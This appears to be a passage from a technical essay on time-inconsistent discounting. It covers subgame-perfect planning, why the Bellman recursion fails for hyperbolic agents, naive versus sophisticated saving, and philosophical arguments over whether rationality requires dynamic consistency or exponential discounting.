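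Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose the even-step policy, which is better at step 1. But the player at step 2 could, for the same reason, switch to the odd-step policy and wait for 3/4. If every player can switch, the agent again delays forever. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning requires more than subgame-perfection, and connects the problem to agreements that a group might later renegotiate. Lattimore and Hutter see the ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights, for which all subgame-perfect policies have the same value as the optimal plan.

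### Why the Bellman recursion fails

Computer scientists usually find an exponential agent's best plan with the Bellman recursion. The value of the present situation is the highest available sum of an immediate reward and γ times the value of the next situation. This works because today's agent values any plan that starts tomorrow at γ times what tomorrow's agent will, so both rank those plans the same way.

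On day 10, an exponential agent with γ = 0.95 values the 150 in the running example at 116.1. Multiplying by 0.95^10 gives 69.5, the correct day-0 value. The hyperbolic agent values the 150 at 75 on day 10. Multiplying by 1/3, its weight for a ten-day delay, gives 25, but the agent actually values the 150 at 37.5 on day 0. The recursion also passes the wrong choice back to day 0, because it selects the 100 on day 10 while the day-0 agent wants the 150.

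Li, Ni and Zhang (2018), in *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control …*, show the effect on a controller that steers a randomly varying quantity towards zero over four steps. It is penalized for its effort at each step and for any error left at the end, with each penalty weighted by 1/(1 + delay). At step 0, it plans to correct 60% of the error at step 1. When it solves the problem again at step 1, it corrects only 50%, because the effort is now immediate.

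A sophisticated agent can work backwards, but it must calculate choices and values separately. It chooses each action using the weights it will have when it acts, then revalues the resulting rewards using the weights from each earlier date. If the discount curve is an average of exponentials, as the hyperbolic curve is, the agent can instead keep one value for each exponential rate. Each value follows an ordinary recursion once the policy is fixed, and the agent uses their average to choose. Tan and colleagues use a continuous-time version of this method.

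### A problem with no equilibrium

In continuous time, whether an equilibrium exists depends on which strategies the agent can use. Tan and colleagues consider an agent that pays a running cost until it chooses to stop, and then pays a fixed fee. The running cost fluctuates randomly with no trend. A stopping rule specifies the cost levels at which the agent stops. The rule is an equilibrium if the agent can never gain by departing from it for a vanishingly short time.

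They prove that no equilibrium exists for some averages of two exponential curves whose rates are far enough apart. For example, none exists if the agent gives equal weight to curves with rates of 4% and 40% a year and the running cost has a volatility of 20% a year. If the second rate is 24% instead, an equilibrium exists.

Suppose the fee is 100. The two discount rates average 22%, so briefly delaying the fee saves discounted cost at a rate of 22 a year. In any equilibrium, the agent must therefore continue while the running cost is below 22. But if it stops only at running costs above 20, then just below the lowest of these it expects the total discounted cost of continuing to exceed 100, and would rather pay the fee at once, so no stopping rule can be an equilibrium.

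This result doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which covers discrete steps. The result also applies only to stopping rules that involve no randomness. *Local time pushed mixed stopping and smooth fit for time-inconsistent stopping problems* (2022) proves that an equilibrium always exists in the real-options problem if the agent can also stop at random in a particular way. Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on how it is defined. Tan and colleagues point out that under Huang and Nguyen-Huu's definition, stopping immediately is always an equilibrium.

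Other continuous-time problems have too many equilibria. In *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015) study an economy whose planners also average two exponential curves and divide output between consumption and investment. They find a continuum of equilibrium strategies, which lead to different long-run levels of capital.

### Who saves more

Knowing about one's own inconsistency doesn't always change how much one saves. Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated consumers spend the same amounts if the utility of consumption is its logarithm.

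A quasi-hyperbolic consumer with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has 100 units to spend over three dates and earns no interest. On date 0 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the best plan makes consumption proportional to the weights, so a naive consumer spends 50 and plans to spend 25 on each later date. On date 1 the weights on the remaining dates are 1 and 0.5, so the consumer spends 33.3 and leaves only 16.7 for date 2.

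The sophisticated consumer foresees spending two-thirds of any savings S on date 1. The utility of that spending is log(2S/3), or log S + log(2/3). The constant log(2/3) doesn't affect the best choice of S, so the sophisticated consumer also spends 50 on date 0, then 33.3 and 16.7. Only a committed consumer spends 50, 25 and 25.

Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, recounts how Pollak used the logarithmic case to correct Strotz. Strotz had argued that a sophisticated consumer acts like an exponential discounter whose rate equals the true curve's rate at zero delay. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.2 per day, consumption would then fall by 20% a day. Pollak's formula takes the whole remaining period into account and, with 30 days left, gives an initial fall of about 8.8% a day.

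In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extend Pollak's result to the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where the curvature parameter θ measures how much the consumer dislikes uneven consumption and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. They prove that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive agent on every date if and only if θ is at least 1. Here are the amounts saved on date 0 in the example.

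| θ | Naive consumer saves | Sophisticated consumer saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 58.9 |

The order changes at θ = 1 because utility changes sign there. The discounted utility of savings S is A × S^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where A depends on how the consumer will divide the savings later. The naive consumer expects the division that looks best today, and so expects more utility from the same savings than the sophisticated consumer does. If θ is below 1, utility is positive, so more utility means a higher A, and extra saving looks more valuable to the naive consumer. If θ is above 1, utility is negative, so more utility means a lower A, and extra saving looks more valuable to the sophisticated consumer.

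This argument holds whatever the shape of the discount curve, even for agents biased towards the future, who save more than they had planned. A campaign to make people aware of their inconsistency would therefore raise saving in this model only if θ is above 1. Groneck and colleagues point out that expecting awareness of a present bias to encourage saving treats the later selves as naive, when they will be sophisticated too.

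The differences in the table are small, but Groneck and colleagues find that they can be large over a longer life. Their result still holds when investment returns are risky, but it can fail when future wages are uncertain or people can't borrow, because the share of wealth people spend then depends on how much they have. A sophisticated saver can use this to influence its later selves, while a naive saver sees no need to.

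### What spending reveals

An observer who sees the consumer spend 50, 33.3 and 16.7 can't tell that a plan has changed, because a consistent consumer with logarithmic utility and date-based weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would plan those amounts from the start. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits Donaldson and Selden (1981) with showing that an unchanging utility function can explain the plan that naive and sophisticated consumers share when utility is logarithmic.

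In *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, James Feigenbaum proves a more general result for naive consumers. He gives them the same kind of utility function as Groneck and colleagues do, and assumes they know their lifespan, income and future interest rates. For every naive consumer with delay-based weights, there is a consistent one with date-based weights who spends as much as the naive one does at each age. If the interest rate is constant or utility is logarithmic, the reverse is also true.

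One of his naive consumers lives from 25 to 80, has logarithmic utility, and gives equal weight to the next 19 years and none to anything later. The matching consistent consumer discounts at about 5.2% a year until age 61 and not at all after that, because the naive consumer's horizon then covers the rest of life.

Feigenbaum concludes that records of household spending alone can't show whether people are consistent. Researchers would also need to ask the same people about their plans at several ages. Spending that doesn't fit exponential discounting is weak evidence of inconsistency, because date-based weights can be consistent without being exponential. For example, Blow and colleagues found that a quasi-hyperbolic model fitted Spanish households better than an exponential one, but their comparison didn't rule out consistent weights that aren't exponential.

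The equivalence is limited because the matching weights depend on the interest rate unless utility is logarithmic, so two consumers who spend the same at one rate may spend differently at another. Willingness to pay for commitment can also distinguish a sophisticated agent from a consistent one, but it cannot identify a naive agent, who sees no more reason to pay than a consistent agent does.

Feigenbaum also proposes using the matching consistent weights to measure a naive consumer's welfare. These weights are derived from what the consumer actually spent, so they necessarily rank that spending above any other affordable plan. By construction, then, holding people to plans they made early in life can only make them worse off by this measure. In the three-date example, the weights rank the actual spending of 50, 33.3 and 16.7 above the 50, 25 and 25 that the consumer wanted on date 0.

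The equivalence also doesn't extend from saving to every kind of choice. In the endless-delay example, a consistent agent that gives positive weight to any step would rather stop there than never collect a reward, so it must eventually behave differently from the naive agent with a two-step horizon. But after watching for only a hundred steps, an observer can't be sure that an agent still waiting is inconsistent, because a very patient consistent agent would also still be waiting.

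## Is dynamic consistency a requirement of rationality?

The hyperbolic agent in the running example abandons its plan to wait for the 150, but each day it chooses what it values most that day. Anyone who calls it irrational must therefore find fault either with its discounting or with the conflict between its preferences on the two days.

Greene distinguishes three views in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. Suppose someone prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but two cookies in eight days to one in seven. A "time neutralist" objects to the first preference, because it gives up pleasure merely to have some sooner. A "social scientist" accepts the first preference but objects to the combination, because in a week the person will want the single cookie immediately. A "permissivist" objects to neither.

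These views differ on whether a rational agent may discount at all, whether its preferences must be consistent over time, and whether its discount weights must be exponential. The last two questions are separate because weights based on calendar dates can be consistent without being exponential.

### The exploitation argument

The best-known argument for consistency has four premises:

1. An inconsistent agent's preferences reverse predictably.
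2. A trader can therefore sell the agent a swap and later sell it the reverse swap.
3. The agent ends up worse off by its own lights.
4. A rational agent would avoid this.

Suppose the hyperbolic agent, with κ = 0.2, owns a claim to the 100 on day 10, and a trader owns a claim to the 150 on day 15. On day 0, the agent values the claims at 33.3 and 37.5, so it would pay up to 4.2 units to swap. The trader charges 3. On day 10, the agent values the 100 at 100 and the 150 at 75, so it would pay up to 25 units to swap back. The trader charges 20.

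| Agent's choices | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accept both swaps | −3 | 80 | 0 |

The trader has the claim to the 150 again and has collected two fees. The agent has the 100 it started with, minus 23 units.

An agent with date-based weights of 1/(1 + 0.2t) would buy the first swap but refuse the second, because on day 10 it still prefers the 150. An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 would do the same, while one with γ = 0.5 would keep the 100 throughout. The argument therefore supports consistency, but it gives no reason to prefer exponential weights to other consistent ones, or patience to impatience.

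The argument also applies to agents that grow more patient. Suppose an agent has a moving horizon of 12 days and owns the 150. On day 0 it would pay to swap the 150 for the 100, and on day 4 it would pay to swap back.

### Testing the premises

The first premise requires a real change of preference. Callender points out that an agent with hyperbolic weights may never have one, if nobody offers it the right pair of rewards. The change may also be too small to matter. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer draft of a paper by Callender, compares someone who always discounts at 5% per step with someone who discounts at 4.99% at one step and 5% at every other. If the larger reward is 100 and comes one step later, the second person's preference reverses only when the smaller reward is between 95 and 95.01. A trader could then charge at most 0.01 units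 for both swaps, compared with 29.2 in the running example.

Callender objects mainly to the second premise. Callender argues that to exploit an agent, a trader must know that the agent will change its mind and at what prices, and that we rarely meet traders who know this. But a trader can exploit the agent with less knowledge. Suppose a trader turns up unannounced on days 0 and 10 and offers to swap either claim for the other for 3 units. The hyperbolic agent will pay both times, even though the trader has predicted nothing. The trader still needs to own the right claims and appear on the right days.

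Philosophers have a similar dispute about beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Some philosophers conclude that such beliefs are irrational, while others conclude only that one shouldn't bet with a bookmaker well-informed enough to offer those bets. Callender thinks the second response is at least as good when the conflict is between preferences.

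The third premise holds in the example whichever day's weights we use. Accepting both swaps leaves the agent worse off than refusing both, by 9.7 units on its day-0 weights and by 20 on its day-10 weights, which exclude the earlier fee. But both sets of weights show a loss only because of the trader. When the agent abandons its plan without paying anyone, it loses 4.2 units by its day-0 weights and gains 25 by its day-10 weights. The argument therefore doesn't show that someone who merely breaks a diet is worse off by their own standards.

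### Whether foresight protects the agent

The fourth premise may be true without ruling out inconsistent preferences, because an agent can sometimes avoid the loss without changing its weights. A sophisticated agent that expects the second offer knows on day 0 that if it buys the 150, it will later pay 20 units to swap back. It therefore refuses the first swap, keeps the 100 and is satisfied with it on day 10.

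But the sophisticated agent's foresight gives the trader another way to make money. Suppose the agent already owns the 150, and the trader announces that on day 10 the agent can swap it for the 100 by paying 20 units. On day 10 the agent would accept, because it would be left with 80 and it then values the 150 at only 75. On day 0, however, it values the 80 at 26.7 and the 150 at 37.5, so it would pay up to 10.8 units that day to stop the trader from offering the swap.

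If it pays 10, it ends up with the 150 minus 10 units. It could have had the 150 without paying by ignoring the trader on day 0 and refusing the offer on day 10, but on day 0 it can't rely on itself to refuse later. The date-based agent would ignore the announcement, because on day 10 it would still value the 150 at 112.5.

A sophisticated agent can escape one scheme and fall victim to another, even though it chooses as well as it can on each day. It could protect itself completely by following its original plan, whatever its present weights are. Strotz rejects this solution, arguing that the fact that a plan was best yesterday is no reason to follow it if another is better today.

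### Whose preferences count

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account. He described an individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother divides the income each year, and they all know that one brother will die every year, starting with the oldest. Each brother cares about the others to different degrees, so a new head of the family may undo his predecessor's plans even if none of the brothers is irrational. If a person's successive selves are like these brothers, a trader can profit from their disagreement without showing that any of them is irrational.

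The comparison doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. Strotz thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable, but he suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years ahead, because he thought they judge well between two distant dates. He distrusted choices that bring immediate pleasure but leave people worse off later.

For the hyperbolic agent, this rule favours patience. Viewed from two years ahead, a reward that arrives five days after another has 99.3% of the earlier reward's weight, compared with 50% when the earlier reward is immediate. The agent's later self could object that it, not the earlier self, has to wait.

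On the opposing view, a foreseeable conflict with one's later self is a defect that an agent has reason to remove. Otherwise an earlier self may spend resources to secure the larger reward, and a later self may spend more to undo this. An agent that could rewrite its own discount weights would end this waste. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would gain 4.2 units by fixing its present discount weights to calendar dates, because it would then wait for the reward of 150.

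This is a good reason to become consistent, but not to adopt exponential weights. By the agent's day-0 standards, the best weights to adopt are its day-0 weights, and an exponential curve could lead it to choose something worse. Which weights it has reason to adopt also depends on when it can first change them. If it can't rewrite its weights until day 10, it will make its day-10 weights permanent and take the 100. Either change would make it consistent from then on, but each would lock in the preferences it has when it makes the change.

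People's tastes also change, and Callender doubts that a rational person must honour old preferences. We would find it strange if someone bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years ago. One could reply that only ultimate preferences must stay fixed, such as the wish for whichever flavour of ice cream one will enjoy most. Callender objects that we could then redescribe almost any change of mind as consistent, so no experiment could test the standard.

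The objection is weaker when the agent foresees the change, since someone who expects to prefer chocolate ice cream next year can plan now to buy it then. Callender also accepts that consistency makes sense over short periods. When we set an alarm at night, we can be fairly sure that in the morning we will be much the same people and still want to earn a living. But he thinks such stable circumstances are rare.

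### From consistency to exponential weights

Even if rationality requires consistency, deriving exponential discounting takes a further premise. Callender reconstructs what he considers the best argument for exponential discounting, although he rejects it. In that argument, the threat of exploitation supports consistency, and a principle of non-arbitrariness supports time invariance. The principle holds that position in time alone is no reason to value something more or less. Consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which gives exponential discounting when combined with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms.

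Greene objects that the non-arbitrariness principle supports a different conclusion. Callender attributes the principle to philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who thought people shouldn't discount their future well-being at all, whereas time invariance requires only that the discount rates, whatever they are, stay the same. Greene compares Callender's reconstruction to arguing for a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who considers all taxation theft.

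The table shows which agents each objection applies to.

| Agent | Open to exploitation? | Discounts for time alone? | Violates time invariance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | No | No | No |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | No | Yes | No |
| Date-based hyperbolic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delay-based hyperbolic | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who defends exponential discounting as the only rational kind must accept the objections in the second and fourth columns but reject the one in the third. Greene asks why a single agent must always discount at the same rate if different agents may discount at different rates. This is a good question about time invariance, and it supports allowing the date-based hyperbolic agent. Greene also concludes that anyone who permits discounting should permit inconsistency, but that doesn't follow from the question alone, because there are separate arguments for consistency.

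Callender's own objection to time invariance is that we can't separate time from what happens in it. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car, because he didn't expect the car to outlast a full tank. People also age and know they will die. These are good reasons to treat dates differently. Callender thinks that moving everything in the world forward by a year, including birthdays and deaths, would do little more than rename the years.

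Greene replies that a preference can be partly arbitrary. If someone takes one cookie now partly because tomorrow's cookies might be stale and partly because now is sooner, we can accept the first reason and criticise the second. The longer draft of Callender's paper answers with the example of a person who won't go to a baseball game because the stadium is too far away. Distance seems to be part of the reason, but the person may mind only the traffic. The example shows that experimenters will have trouble telling the two kinds of reason apart, but it doesn't show that nearness alone is a good reason.

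### Neutrality about the present and about the calendar

Callender later gave a stronger version of the case for exponential discounting in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, but left open whether it succeeds. He distinguishes an event's tensed location in time (past, present or future), which changes as time passes, from its tenseless location (its date), which stays fixed.

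Neutrality about tensed location amounts to dynamic consistency, and neutrality about tenseless location amounts to time invariance. Someone who is neutral in both ways must therefore have stationary preferences.

Another argument for consistency doesn't depend on a trader who exploits changing preferences. If nothing has changed except which day is "now", it is hard to think of a good reason for a preference between a reward on day 10 and one on day 15 to change. This makes it a better argument for consistency than the threat of exploitation.

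Neutrality about the calendar is less plausible, since it seems to rule out caring whether champagne arrives on one's birthday. Callender favours a reply by the philosopher Steele, who would include such preferences in the utility of the outcome. Champagne on a birthday then counts as a different good from champagne on another day, and the discount weights represent only nearness to the present.

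This reply makes the exponential form correct but leaves it with little content because, as in Strotz's model, utilities that vary with the date can turn an exponential curve into any positive date-based weights. An agent with weights of 1/(1 + 0.2t) would therefore pass Steele's test, and only inconsistent agents would fail it.

### Whether to discount at all

Neither kind of neutrality fixes the discount rate. An agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay satisfies both, and so does one that doesn't discount. To rule out discounting, Callender considers a stricter principle under which the delivery date doesn't matter at all. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then prefer it even if the blue car came immediately and the red one in a hundred years. (His formula for the principle compares only rewards that arrive on the same date, so exponential discounters satisfy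 it too. The ban on discounting comes from his explanation in words.)

Dynamically consistent discounting is still open to some of the strongest objections to discounting. If the weight given to an injury falls by a constant 5% for each year of delay, preventing one injury today counts as much as preventing about 169 such injuries in a century. Because this discounting is exponential, someone who applies it consistently will not reverse that judgement as the century passes, so people who find the judgement unacceptable are objecting to the weights themselves.

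Most economists avoid such objections because, following David Hume, they criticise preferences only for conflicting with one another. The longer draft of Callender's paper suggests that this approach can take us as far as exponential discounting but no further. Greene agrees that the dispute depends on whether we can criticise what a person prefers, and argues that if we can, we should reject discounting altogether.

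Lowry and Peterson (2016), in *Pure Time Preference*, defend preferences based on time alone. They argue that when two options have equal intrinsic value, the values cancel out and give us no reason to be indifferent, so we may prefer the sooner option. This defence works best for equal rewards, but a discounter also accepts a smaller reward because it comes sooner.

### Inconsistency from concern for the future

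Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that inconsistency can come from caring about one's overall well-being on future days, and not just the utility of what happens on those days. People often blame inconsistency on caring too little about the future, but this kind comes from taking more of the future into account, because well-being on any day also depends on what lies ahead. For example, someone who has won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks will already be better off next week.

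An exponential agent's well-being equals today's utility plus γ times tomorrow's well-being. It cares about the day after tomorrow only through tomorrow's well-being. Galperti and Strulovici compare this to grandparents who want their grandchildren to be happy only because it makes the children's parents happy. They think a fully forward-looking agent should care directly about its well-being on every later day:

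W_k = r_k + q_1 × W_(k+1) + q_2 × W_(k+2) + …

Here W_k is well-being on day k, r_k is that day's utility, and the q's are the weights on later well-being.

Tomorrow's utility then has a weight of q_1. Utility two days ahead has a weight of q_1² + q_2, because it affects today's well-being both directly and through tomorrow's well-being. The ratio of day 2's weight to day 1's is therefore (q_1² + q_2)/q_1 on day 0 and q_1 on day 1. These are equal only if q_2 is zero, so an agent that cares directly about its well-being two days ahead is inconsistent.

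Galperti and Strulovici prove a more general version, assuming that preferences are time invariant. The additive case above doesn't need this assumption, because the same calculation works if the q's vary with the date. Letting them vary therefore wouldn't make the agent consistent.

Quasi-hyperbolic weights on utility are a special case, which arises when the weight on well-being n days ahead is v × a^n, where v measures how vividly the agent imagines its future well-being. Then β = v/(1 + v) and δ = (1 + v) × a. The earlier values of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 correspond to v = 1.5 and a = 0.396.

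| Days ahead | Weight on well-being | Resulting weight on utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.582 |

Over a limited number of days, δ can even be above 1. With v = 3 and a = 0.3, the weights on utility today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, 0.9 and 1.08. The agent would rather open a good bottle of wine in two days than today, because it values looking forward to the wine. It would schedule an unpleasant medical examination for tomorrow, when the weight on utility is lowest, but when tomorrow comes, it will want to put the examination off another day.

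Galperti and Strulovici conclude that inconsistency should be the rule if people naturally care about their future in this way. They also suggest that present preferences may measure welfare better for a quasi-hyperbolic agent than for an exponential one, because the quasi-hyperbolic agent's preferences depend directly on its well-being on every later day.

The argument shows that inconsistency need not come from short-sightedness, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must be inconsistent. An exponential agent also gives weight to utility on every future day. The fully forward-looking agent counts some of that utility more than once, directly and again through the well-being of earlier days. An agent that weighted every day's utility equally would care about its whole future without this repetition, and it would keep its plans. The welfare proposal also leaves Strotz's question open,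 since the preferences the agent holds on day 0 conflict with those it holds on day 1.

In *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, Dimitri and van Eijck also study agents that discount the welfare of their future selves. Their agent receives one unit of utility every day forever. Each self counts its own payoffs up to some date and then the welfare of a fixed number of later selves. Dimitri and van Eijck call the weights "time consistent" if every self has the same total welfare, no matter when it switches from counting payoffs to counting welfare.

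If each self counts the welfare of only one later self, the weights on payoffs must be exponential. If it counts the welfare of two, the weights can be 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.32, 0.32, 0.256, 0.256 and so on, which resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting. These weights add up to 5, the same total as for a self that counts today's payoff plus 0.4 times the welfare of each of the next two selves (1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5).

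Such an agent can still break its plans. On day 0, it values a reward of 100 on day 2 at 40 and one of 150 on day 4 at 48, so it plans to wait. On day 2, it values them at 100 and 60, so it takes the smaller reward. Dimitri and van Eijck say that agents of this kind are consistent in the standard sense if they reconsider only at fixed intervals, which here would be every two days. That is true while both rewards are in the future, but not in this example, because the smaller reward is available on the day the agent reconsiders.
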